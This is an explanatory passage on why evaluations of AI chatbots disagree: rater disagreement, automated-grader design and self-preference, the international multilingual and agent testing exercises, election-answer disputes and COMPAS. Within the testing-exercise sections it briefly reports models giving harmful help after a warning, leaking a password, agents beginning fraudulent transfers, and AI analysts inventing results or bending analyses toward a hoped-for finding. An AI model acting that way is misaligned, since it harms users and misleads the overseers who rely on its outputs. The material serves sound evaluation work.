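A low alpha can result from careless rating or from a difference in values, and alpha alone doesn't show which. In interviews, one psychiatrist said they always asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third about whether the reply suited the person's culture. Averaging their scores made them more reliable by another common measure, with real differences between replies accounting for about 27% of the variation in single scores and 53% in three-person averages. But when one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average of 3 doesn't match either psychiatrist's judgment.

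A high alpha does not prove that an evaluation is good either. The supplier could raise alpha by recruiting raters who think alike, or by replacing the criterion "courteous" with "contains the word please". Agreement measured on one chatbot also does not carry over to another. On the same quality, the psychiatrists' scores for GPT-5's replies deviated from their average by 0.92 points, compared with 0.76 for Grok-4, the next most divisive model. The supplier should therefore measure agreement again if it changes the model behind its chatbot.

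### Who the raters are

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) records disagreement between raters, most of which evaluators used to treat as noise. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced by age and ethnicity, and had each of them judge the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Most projects use three to five raters per conversation. The researchers kept each person's votes along with their age group, gender and ethnicity.

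The researchers discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These checks are sensible but can remove people with unusual standards. The psychiatrist who gave almost every reply a 2 for marking an AI's limits would have come close to failing such a check.

Among the remaining 104 raters, some groups agreed with one another more than others did, but the ranking depended on the statistic. Latino raters agreed most by one measure, and white raters by two others.

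Later studies have examined whether groups rate replies differently. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) reports that men rated chatbot replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated the replies as 27.9% more sensitive than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 58% more sensitive than white participants did. The analysis adjusted for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity together. The percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than differences in average score.

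Two studies of AI-generated images found a similar gap between women and men. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then compared the panels' verdicts. For every type of harm, panels of women flagged 9 to 14 more images than panels of men, and they flagged most of the images that men did. South Asian, Latino and Black panels flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that other raters had marked safe.

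*Just a strange pic* (2025) removed 350 sexual or gender-related items, and the difference between women's and men's ratings hardly changed. This suggests that the difference is not mainly due to women objecting to how images portray women.

These are averages, and people within a group still disagree. Aroyo and colleagues use demographic labels as rough stand-ins for experiences that are hard to measure directly. At the electricity supplier, whether a rater has ever been unable to pay a bill may matter more than their age or sex, so the teams should ask about it when they recruit. The two teams should also avoid hiring from the same online panel, so that their raters are less likely to share blind spots.

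### Majority votes, group results and distributions

Suppose 20 raters, five of whom have been in debt to an energy company, judge two replies to a customer who cannot pay.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority verdict | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| All 20 raters | 14 accept, 6 reject | 14 accept, 6 reject |
| Five raters who have been in debt | 1 accepts, 4 reject | 4 accept, 1 rejects |
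| Fifteen other raters | 13 accept, 2 reject | 10 accept, 5 reject |

A majority vote gives both replies the same mark as a reply that all 20 people accept. That is reasonable when raters are trying to establish a fact, since the majority will usually correct occasional mistakes. It works badly when a minority has a reason to object, because the verdict then depends on how many of that minority the team happened to recruit.

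The full distribution, 14 to 6, shows that people disagree about both replies. Only the results by group show that Reply A fails most of the people it was meant for. However, five raters is a very small sample. If four of them reject a reply, the share of all indebted customers who would reject it could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The team would need to recruit more raters from this group or combine their verdicts over many replies. It should also choose the groups in advance, since anyone who compares 20 groupings will probably find a difference by chance.

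Small panels create another problem for corroboration. If 30% of customers would reject a certain reply, a majority of a random five-person panel will reject it about one time in six. Two teams that each used such a panel would reach opposite verdicts on that reply about 27% of the time, even with the same rubric and the same population of raters. If the teams keep every individual vote instead of only the majority verdict, they can see that the reply was contested and still calculate the majority later.

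### How the design of an automated grader changes its verdicts

An automated grader costs far less than a panel of people, but somebody still has to choose the model, write its instructions and pick a rating scale. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested the effect of these choices for ten recent models.

In one experiment, automated graders rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity on four scales. The researchers converted all the scores to a scale of 1 to 7 for comparison with average human ratings. Across both tasks, the graders' average scores were within 0.11 points of the human averages, partly because ratings that were too high cancelled out ratings that were too low. But on individual sentences, 83% of the grader designs missed the human toxicity rating by more than half a point on average.

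Changing the rating scale alone could move the measured bias on toxicity by up to 0.93 points. Most of the problem came from a scale running from −3 to 3, on which graders rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average. The researchers suspect that graders treated zero as "neutral" when it was meant to be the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. With that scale excluded, the choice of scale changed toxicity bias by only 0.07 points on average. Longer instructions with examples also reduced the problem.

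The different grader designs agreed with one another much more than the human raters did. On toxicity, their alpha was 0.96, compared with 0.68 for the raters. A grader can match the average of 15 people without showing how widely those people differ, which is a serious drawback when the criterion is contestable.

In another experiment, automated graders marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong after being given the correct answers. They were 96.5% accurate on average, but they made different kinds of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a grader's mistakes in which it passes a wrong answer. Detailed instructions lowered leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 percentage points.

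At 96.5% accuracy, a grader makes about 21 mistakes in 600. Lowering its leniency from 81.3% to 52.4% would reduce the reported pass rate by about 2 points, and a 56.1-point change in leniency would move it by about 4 points. A change in leniency alone could therefore bring the supplier's 92% below a pass mark of 90%.

The accuracy figure also overstates how reliable the graders are. The researchers treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the grader designs agreed on it, and judged only the remaining 47 answers by hand. On those 47, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Replies about green levies probably resemble these ambiguous answers more than the clear ones.

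No model was consistently the best grader. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the twelve toxicity set-ups and ninth in two others. The researchers found that averaging three models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%, and they recommend combining two or three.

Different graders can support opposite conclusions. Liu and colleagues varied the writing style of patients' questions and had graders record whether the chatbot's answer advised seeing a doctor. On the same set of answers, one grader found this advice more often when the question lacked detail and another found it less often, and both differences were statistically significant. A significance test accounts for chance in which answers the researchers sampled, but not for a grader's consistent bias, so a larger sample would only have made both results look more certain. Liu and colleagues used small models that were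 well behind the best of their time, and found no significant differences by patients' race or gender. A better grader might contradict others less often, but the supplier could not learn whether it does from a significance test on that grader's verdicts alone.

### Preference for their own outputs

Automated graders' bias towards their own text is hard to measure because a strong model may rank its own text first on merit, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes attempts to separate bias from merit, for example by using tasks with checkable answers.

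*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each model gave its own answer to a medical question with the rank other models gave the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Models also favoured answers from their developer's other models by about the same amount. The models used for comparison may have biases too, but an answer's quality alone cannot explain why the model that wrote it ranks it higher than the others do.

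Hiding the models' names from the graders made the bias slightly larger, and removing the rubric did not weaken it. The researchers conclude that models favour their own kind of answer even without recognising it as theirs. This is plausible, since a model that tends to include a crisis line in its replies may also tend to reward replies that contain one. The supplier should therefore avoid grading its chatbot with the model the chatbot runs on, or with another model from the same developer.

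### The safety institutes' multilingual exercise

Government institutes have compared an automated grader with human annotators in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the project, which Singapore led in early 2025 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

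The institutes started with English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions). They translated more than 6,000 prompts, often by machine with a native speaker checking the translations. Singapore ran the tests, and a third model graded the replies. Each institute then had its own annotators judge whether the replies in its languages were acceptable and whether they were refusals. Japan and Australia also ran tests themselves in Japanese and Mandarin.

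Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. In six languages, the automated grader's verdicts differed from the annotators' more than 5% of the time.

| Language | Grader differed from people | A problem that annotators reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 18.9% | The grader missed about half of the unacceptable replies in one set |
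| Telugu | 15.0% | It accepted instructions for a deepfake advert because a note on ethics followed |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | It accepted a reply that leaked the first letter of a secret name |
| Farsi | 8.9% | It missed refusals unless they came at the start of a reply |
| French | 8.3% | It overlooked a leaked password |
| Korean | 6.7% | Many replies did not fit a simple choice between acceptable and unacceptable |

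The automated grader and human annotators disagreed most often over replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. One user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would require and advised consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted the reply because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

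The grader made other mistakes by reading replies too literally. In the French test, a model that was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret said it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". The grader recorded that the model had protected the secret. In the Malay test, the grader looked for the exact word "backpropagation" and missed a reply that discussed the same idea in other words.

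How well the grader knows a language does not explain all of this. Both models answered in English when asked a Telugu question about a deepfake advert, and the grader still accepted the harmful reply. More than 75% of one model's replies to Telugu prompts were in English.

The Japanese results show how much the grader could distort a score. In one set of 400 replies from the first model, annotators rejected 81, but the grader accepted 40 of those. Its pass rate would have been 90%, compared with the annotators' 80%. For the second model, the grader accepted 19 of the 30 replies that annotators rejected. Raw agreement on acceptability was higher for the second model, 95% against 90%, but kappa calculated from these counts is lower, 0.52 against 0.62.

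The grader never rejected a reply that the Japanese annotators accepted, so people checking only the replies it failed would have found no mistakes. But of the 359 replies from the first model that the grader passed, about one in nine was unacceptable. Human checks should therefore include a random sample of the replies that the grader passes. In Kiswahili, the grader also rejected some replies that people accepted.

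The percentages in the table seem to combine disagreements about safety with disagreements about what counts as a refusal. In French, people and the grader agreed on acceptability 97% of the time, but disagreed about refusals in 8% of cases on two of the three prompt sets. A reply that changes the subject can be safe whether or not it counts as a refusal. Annotators noted that models often avoided a blunt "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it could seem impolite.

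The human verdicts also have problems. Annotators could see which model had written each reply and what the grader had decided, which may have pulled their verdicts towards the grader's and made the gaps look smaller. Farsi and Telugu each had only one annotator. Korea used four reviewers, who often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading.

Annotators also applied the shared guidelines differently. The Cantonese annotator accepted a reply that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because it included a warning and the guidelines seemed to allow this. Annotators in other languages rejected replies with much the same structure. The French and English annotators disagreed about whether similar replies on disabling copyright protection were detailed enough to be useful. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the differences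 between English and other languages to the content of the replies rather than to the annotators.

The Cantonese annotator applied Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright, so a prompt asking the model to infringe that copyright no longer tested anything.

### What the later exercise found about graders

The institutes' next exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or file search. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe its tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two graders read everything each agent did, including its stated reasoning and its use of tools. After criticism of the earlier arrangement, the institutes kept the graders' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet.

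In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one automated grader disagreed with human raters on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, with an average of about 23%. The other disagreed on 23% to 41%, with an average of about 28%. These rates are higher than in the multilingual exercise, but the models, tasks and languages also changed, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from hiding the verdicts.

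Sometimes the graders misclassified the task. In one case a user told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the graders classified the request as harmless. In other cases they classified the request as harmful but passed an agent that had started carrying it out before pausing to ask a question. Human raters failed the agent because it had started. One grader recorded that an agent had begun a task, then labelled the response an "outright refusal".

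The two automated graders were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so a company cannot safely correct for leniency by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. UK AISI concluded that graders could indicate a direction but could not reliably replace people in judging what agents do. Both exercises used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may be too pessimistic for current graders.

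The human annotators also disagreed over whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some gave nearly every task a pass or fail, while others were quicker to mark difficult ones "not applicable". Seah and colleagues left the "not applicable" tasks out of the disagreement rates, so those rates exclude some of the cases the annotators found hardest to judge.

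## How to find the source of a disagreement

Suppose the electricity supplier asks both teams to test another claim: that customers who write to the chatbot about paying their bills get acceptable advice. The internal team finds 20 unacceptable replies in 500, or 4%. The independent team finds 44 in 400, or 11%. Each team asked every question once, then scored the replies with its own automated grader and its own rubric. (The case and its figures are again invented.)

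At least six things could have caused the gap between the two figures, and the supplier would respond differently to each. Averaging the figures or asking which team got it wrong is therefore premature.

| Possible cause | How to check it | What settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration | Compare the records, then resend one team's prompts through the other team's copy of the chatbot | Whether the failure rate changes with the copy |
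| Chance | Calculate how often luck alone would produce the gap | Whether the gap is far outside the usual range |
| Test set | Have one grader score both teams' replies | Whether the two sets still get different rates |
| Raters or grader | Have both graders score the same replies | Whether the rates differ on identical replies |
| Rubric | Give one grader each rubric in turn | Whether its verdicts change |
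| Definition | Ask each team to justify its verdicts on disputed replies | Whether a team stands by its rule once it sees the consequences |

These checks are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Testing whether chance could explain the disagreement takes a minute and could come first, but a significance test can't distinguish two versions of a chatbot from two ways of testing it. It is safer to start by confirming that both teams tested the same thing. Somebody should also recalculate both percentages from the locked files, in case one team counted unanswered messages as failures and the other excluded them.

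### Checking the configuration

The teams first compare their written records of the configuration. Matching records are good evidence that the configurations were the same, but not proof, since a record can be out of date or omit a setting.

A more direct check is to send the independent team's 400 prompts again, once to its own copy of the chatbot and once to the internal team's. The rerun on its own copy shows how much replies vary when nothing has changed. Suppose the independent team's grader originally rejected 44 replies, and now rejects 46 from its own team's copy and 41 from the internal team's. The two copies then differ by about as much as two runs of the same copy. There could still be a small difference between the copies, but not one large enough to explain most of a seven-point gap.

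If the internal team's copy had produced only 18 unacceptable replies, the supplier could stop and find out how that copy differed. It would also have to ask which copy customers were using.

### The dispute over voting answers in 2026

Configuration was at issue in a public argument about chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to ask seven AI products voters' questions, worded as in popular Google searches. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. The share was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

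NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported Anthropic's reply that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, which programmers use to build products on Claude. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection was reasonable. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* describes a banner on Claude.ai, the consumer website, that points people who ask about registration or polling places to a nonpartisan voting service. A tester working through the developer interface could miss it. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* describes a January 2024 test of five models through developer interfaces, and includes the caveat that these don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots.

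The retest was also the right response, because it varied the factor in dispute. A larger retest would settle more. If Claude's true error rate were one in three, a retest of 100 answers could easily show a rate anywhere from 24% to 43%, which is too wide a range to rule out a modest benefit from the safeguards.

The date of the retest also matters because the products were changing in October 2026. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), dated October 14, described stronger election safeguards. The next day, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would draw on a database run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reported that information from the same nonprofit was live in ChatGPT by October 20. A sample from October could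 mix answers from before and after such changes, or miss the changes entirely.

Other election tests have had the same trouble. CyberScoop reports that between two rounds of one study, Google AI suddenly stopped writing summaries for election queries in incognito mode and gave only links. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversations as other factors that can change a chatbot's answers, but few testers record all of these.

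A cleaner test would send the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and show raters the whole screen, including any banner. If the web answers were much better, the nonprofit's figure would be a poor guide to Claude.ai. It could still be a fair guide to products that other companies build on the developer interface, whose users may never see Anthropic's banner.

The voting dispute is easier to resolve than the supplier's in one respect, because the answers are mostly factual. Anyone can check a registration deadline with the state's election office, and most of the nonprofit's case rests on errors that can be checked against known facts. The nonprofit did rely on judgement when it estimated that 5.9% of the voting answers could mislead a voter, for instance into skipping a required step.

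### Checking for chance

Once the supplier knows that both teams tested the same chatbot, it can ask whether luck explains the gap. Each team used a limited number of prompts, and a different set of similar prompts would have given a slightly different percentage.

The usual test starts by assuming that the two tests have the same underlying failure rate. The best estimate of that rate, p, comes from pooling the results: 64 unacceptable replies in 900, or about 7.1%. The test then compares the observed gap with the gap that luck would typically produce:

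z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two teams' rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of replies. The numerator is 0.07 and the denominator, the standard error, is about 0.017, so z is about 4.1. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because if the underlying rates were equal, a gap this large in either direction would occur about once in 20,000 pairs of tests.

The calculation also gives a plausible range for the gap (the 95% confidence interval) of about 3.5 to 10.5 points, so the supplier shouldn't rely much on the exact figure of seven.

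Whether this difference is statistically significant depends heavily on sample size. If the teams had collected only 100 replies each and found 4 and 11 unacceptable ones, the percentages would be the same, but z would be about 1.9, just below the conventional threshold of 1.96. It would then make sense to collect more replies before looking for a deeper cause.

The test also assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose each team had written a few dozen scenarios and reworded each one ten times. A chatbot that mishandles one wording will often mishandle the others, so ten rewordings provide less evidence than ten different prompts. The effective-number formula for raters also applies to prompts. If results for the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, each group of ten counts as about 2.7 independent prompts, and z falls from 4.1 to about 2.1. The gap is still significant by the usual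 standard, but chance alone would produce one at least this large in about 1 of 30 pairs of tests.

In the supplier's case, the prompts were all different, so the gap needs another explanation.

### Swapping prompts and graders

The teams' evaluations differ in both the prompts and the grader. To separate the effects of the two, each team's grader scores the replies that the other team collected. This takes little extra work because the chatbot doesn't have to generate new replies. Each grader uses its own rubric, without access to the other grader's verdicts.

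Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Internal grader | Independent grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies to internal prompts | 20 of 500 (4%) | 35 of 500 (7%) |
| Replies to independent prompts | 30 of 400 (7.5%) | 44 of 400 (11%) |

Changing the prompts raises the failure rate by 3.5 points with the internal grader (from 4% to 7.5%) and by 4 points with the independent grader (from 7% to 11%), an average of 3.75. Changing the grader raises the rate by 3 points on the internal prompts and 3.5 on the independent ones, an average of 3.25. The two averages add up to the seven-point gap, so the prompts account for slightly more than half of it and the grader for the rest.

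The averages are needed because the answer depends slightly on whether the prompts or the grader changes first. Someone who starts from the internal result and changes the prompts first will attribute 3.5 points to each. Someone who changes the grader first will attribute 3 points to the grader and 4 to the prompts. The difference here is only half a point, which hardly matters.

Suppose three of the four results had been 4%, and the fourth, from the independent grader on the independent prompts, had been 11%. By the same arithmetic, the prompts and the grader would each account for 3.5 points, although changing either one alone would have had no effect. This could happen if only the independent grader penalised replies for leaving out debt advice, and only the independent prompts came from customers in debt. The supplier should look at all four results before it quotes the averages.

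### What the split leaves open

The split doesn't show which team is right. The independent grader might be catching bad replies that the internal grader misses, or it might be rejecting good ones. Both graders might also be too lenient. The four figures in the table could be the same even if debt advisers would have rejected 15% of the replies to the internal prompts.

The split also does not rule out a difference in configuration. Each team's stored replies came from its own copy of the chatbot, so any difference between the copies remains after the graders are swapped and would be counted as an effect of the prompts. This is another reason to check the configuration first.

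The graders can also disagree about individual replies more than the overall rates show. The internal grader rejected 20 replies to the internal prompts and the independent grader rejected 35. If all 20 are among the 35, the graders disagree about 15 replies. If only five are, they disagree about 45 and have quite different ideas of a bad reply, even though their overall rates differ by only three points. The teams have to compare verdicts reply by reply to find out how much the graders disagree.

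Suppose they do this and find that the independent grader rejected everything the internal grader rejected, plus 15 more replies to the internal prompts and 14 more to the independent prompts. The supplier can then estimate that the grader accounts for 3.25 points of the gap, give or take about 1.2, and the prompts for 3.75 points, give or take about 3.3. The estimate for the grader is more precise because both graders judged the same replies, while the comparison between prompts uses two different sets. These margins are too wide for the supplier to tell the board that the prompts mattered more.

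Only 29 disputed replies now remain, which people can read in a morning. If three debt advisers agree that 25 of the 29 are unacceptable, the supplier has a good reason to prefer the stricter grader for these cases, at least by debt advisers' standards. The supplier would still need the advisers to read a random sample of the replies that both graders passed, since both graders can miss the same faults.

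### Why the prompts gave different rates

The part of the gap caused by the prompts could come from the mix of topics or from harder questions within each topic. To tell these apart, the teams sort both sets of prompts into the same topic groups and compare the rates group by group, using one grader throughout. They should choose the groups in advance, as with groups of raters.

Suppose the independent grader's verdicts divide like this.

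| | Routine questions about payment | Customers who cannot pay | All prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal prompts | 20 of 400 (5%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 35 of 500 (7%) |
| Independent prompts | 10 of 200 (5%) | 34 of 200 (17%) | 44 of 400 (11%) |

The chatbot performs about equally well on both teams' routine questions and nearly equally well on their hardship messages. The prompt sets differ mainly in their mix, with hardship messages making up a fifth of the internal prompts and half of the independent ones. If the independent prompts had the internal team's mix, their failure rate would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 17%, or 7.4%. That is close to the internal prompts' 7%, so the difference in mix explains almost all of the prompts' share of the disagreement.

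The supplier can now look for evidence about which mix is more realistic. If a random sample of live conversations shows that 30% of the customers who ask about payment cannot pay, the overall failure rate by the independent grader's standard is between 8% and 8.6%, a figure neither team had reported.

If the independent team's routine questions had instead failed at 12% and the internal team's at 5%, the mix of questions would explain little, and somebody would have to read the failures. They might find that the independent team wrote longer messages or asked two questions at once. They could test the second explanation by adding another question to 50 of the internal team's prompts and checking whether the failure rate rises.

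The supplier should be wary of stopping at an overall rate. The two teams nearly agree that the chatbot fails about one in six customers who cannot pay, and the board probably cares more about that rate than about the average.

### Grader, rubric and definition

The grader's share of the gap also has more than one possible cause, because swapping graders changed both the grading model and the rubric. The teams can separate the effects of these two changes with two more runs on the 500 replies to the internal prompts.

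| | Internal rubric | Independent rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team's grading model | 20 rejected | 32 rejected |
| Independent team's grading model | 22 rejected | 35 rejected |

Changing the rubric adds 12 or 13 rejections, and changing the model adds two or three, so the teams should read the two rubrics side by side. If changing the model had made the larger difference, they would have needed to compare each model's verdicts with human verdicts and replace or recalibrate the worse model.

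They can then test individual lines. Suppose the independent rubric fails any reply that doesn't tell a struggling customer where to get free debt advice, and the internal rubric has no such rule. The teams delete that line and rerun the internal team's model. Rejections drop from 32 to 23, so the line accounts for nine of the 12 extra rejections. Anthropic found the faulty line in its coding assistant's system prompt in much the same way, by removing lines one at a time.

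Human raters make this slower. A person who has spent a week applying one rubric can't forget it before applying another, so the supplier would need fresh raters for each combination. It could save money by having them judge a sample that includes all the disputed replies and an equal number of undisputed ones, in random order. If new raters using the old rubric give different verdicts from the original raters, the choice of raters contributes to the disagreement. If verdicts change only when the rubric does, the rubric contributes to it.

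The last step is to find out why the rubrics differ. The supplier can ask the internal team whether it would add the rule about debt advice. If the team says yes, and that it never thought of the rule, the difference was an oversight, and the team can correct its rubric and score its replies again. But the team may say no, because a customer who asks for a few more days to pay may be insulted by a referral to a debt charity. In that case the teams mean different things by acceptable advice, and more testing will not settle which meaning is right. Each team should write down its reasons before it hears the other's, since people in a meeting tend to adopt the view of whoever speaks first.

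A difference in definition can change a figure more than anything else on the list. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI of four chatbots' answers to questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% of them failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Two teams could score the same answers without mistakes and still end up 54 percentage points apart if one counted only factual errors and the other counted all three kinds of failure.

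Headlines can hide differences in what studies count. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. Innovating for the Public Good's 13.9% figure covers outdated or inaccurate answers. The first figure includes incomplete answers and the second doesn't, so they may not conflict.

A written definition helps, but people may still interpret it differently. In the January 2024 test, Proof News gave its teams of election officials, journalists and AI experts written definitions of four faults. The teams struggled most with "biased", whose definition covered stereotypes, suppressed information, favoured groups and unsupported political preference, and their comments showed a wide range of interpretations. Raters who share a rubric can therefore still disagree about definitions, and that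 disagreement can be mistaken for careless rating.

### How large a gap to expect

This checking would be unnecessary if competent teams usually got similar results. Psychologists have tested this by giving several teams the same question and letting each design its own study.

In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) asked 15 research teams to design studies of five hypotheses about moral judgement, negotiation and unconscious associations. They randomly assigned each of more than 15,000 participants to one version of each study, so differences between versions can't come from one team having recruited unusual people.

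For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the narrowest spread, the estimates ranged from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. When the researchers combined all the results, they found overall support for two of the five hypotheses.

Landy and colleagues found that practically none of the variation was due to some teams being better at designing studies. If the same holds for AI evaluation, the supplier can't resolve its disagreement by asking which team has the better reputation.

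It may not hold to the same degree. Academic psychologists designing short experiments probably differ less in skill than a company's developers and a small debt charity would. The supplier's teams also measured a simple failure rate, which leaves fewer design choices than testing a hypothesis about moral judgement.

Teams can reach different conclusions from the same data because they analyse it differently. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes the best-known study of this kind, in which 29 teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Another study gave 73 teams the same question about immigration policy, and their estimates also varied substantially. Bertran and colleagues attribute such differences to an accumulation of reasonable choices, such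 as which other factors to adjust for, rather than to error or lack of expertise.

These experiments are slow and expensive with people, so Bertran and colleagues ran similar ones with AI agents. They ran about 5,000 analyses with four language models on three datasets, including the one about referees. Each agent received the data, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made every other decision itself. A separate AI auditor discarded about a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The remaining analyses still gave different results, and for a question about television news and political views they differed even on the direction of the effect.

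The researchers also varied the agents' instructions. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but telling it to look for supporting results made a large one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical instructions and those that pushed hardest for support. The auditor narrowed this gap but did not close it. The auditor was also one of the four models under test, which is a weakness because graders tend to favour their own kind of output.

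This suggests that the supplier should focus more on what each team did than on what it hoped to find. An internal team that expects a good result but follows rules it wrote in advance probably doesn't distort the figure much. A team that tries several rubrics and reports the most favorable result could distort it badly, even if every rubric was defensible.

Some of the variation arises without anyone intending it. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models analyse records of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, with ten runs for each combination of settings. Runs with identical settings sometimes gave different estimates, mainly because of small decisions about sorting, missing values and which records to include. Most runs still found no significant relationship between the number of appointments and the rate of reappointment.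 The supplier's teams make similar small decisions when they discard garbled replies or merge duplicate prompts.

Detailed instructions can reduce the spread of estimates. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's original result. The supplier could test its own documentation this way. If an outsider follows the internal team's written method and matches the team's 4%, the document probably contains the choices that matter, but a result of 7% would mean that something important is missing.

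None of these studies gives a normal gap for chatbot evaluations, but the supplier's own figures show how easily one arises. By the independent grader's standard, raising the proportion of customers who cannot pay from 20% to 50% raises the failure rate on the independent team's prompts from 7.4% to 11%. Both proportions are defensible before anyone has looked at the live conversations. Together with a rubric that doesn't require debt advice, this difference in proportions can explain the whole gap between 4% and 11% without incompetence on either side.

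The supplier can measure the normal gap between the two teams' figures by having both teams test each new version of the chatbot. If the independent team's figure is usually six to eight points higher, a seven-point gap is normal, but a jump to 15 points or a drop to zero is worth investigating. A drop to zero might mean that the chatbot has improved for customers who cannot pay, or that one team has started using the other's prompts.

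## When the teams define bias or harm differently

Suppose the electricity supplier has ruled out every other cause of its two teams' conflicting results, and the teams still disagree about whether a reply to a struggling customer must mention free debt advice. Each team has measured its own criterion correctly, and the chatbot meets one criterion but not the other.

The best-studied dispute of this kind concerned software that predicts crime.

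### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

The company Northpointe sold COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Judges in Broward County, Florida, could see the scores when they decided whom to release before trial. In May 2016 Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*. They had obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in the county in 2013 and 2014 and checked which of them faced new charges within two years.

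ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

Northpointe published a reply by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan that July. They measured how often defendants with high scores reoffended, because a judge sees the score before knowing who will reoffend and has to decide how far to trust it. The groups were nearly equal on that measure, and Northpointe concluded that the tool was not biased.

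| ProPublica's Broward County data | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

All four rows come from the same data, and neither side miscalculated. ProPublica measured how often people who did not reoffend were still scored as high risk, which matters to a defendant who will stay out of trouble. Northpointe addressed what a judge needs to know, which is how likely a defendant with a given score is to reoffend.

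### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed how the two measures are connected:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags as risky. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it doesn't flag. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. ProPublica compared FPR and FNR between the groups, and Northpointe compared PPV.

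Take two invented groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
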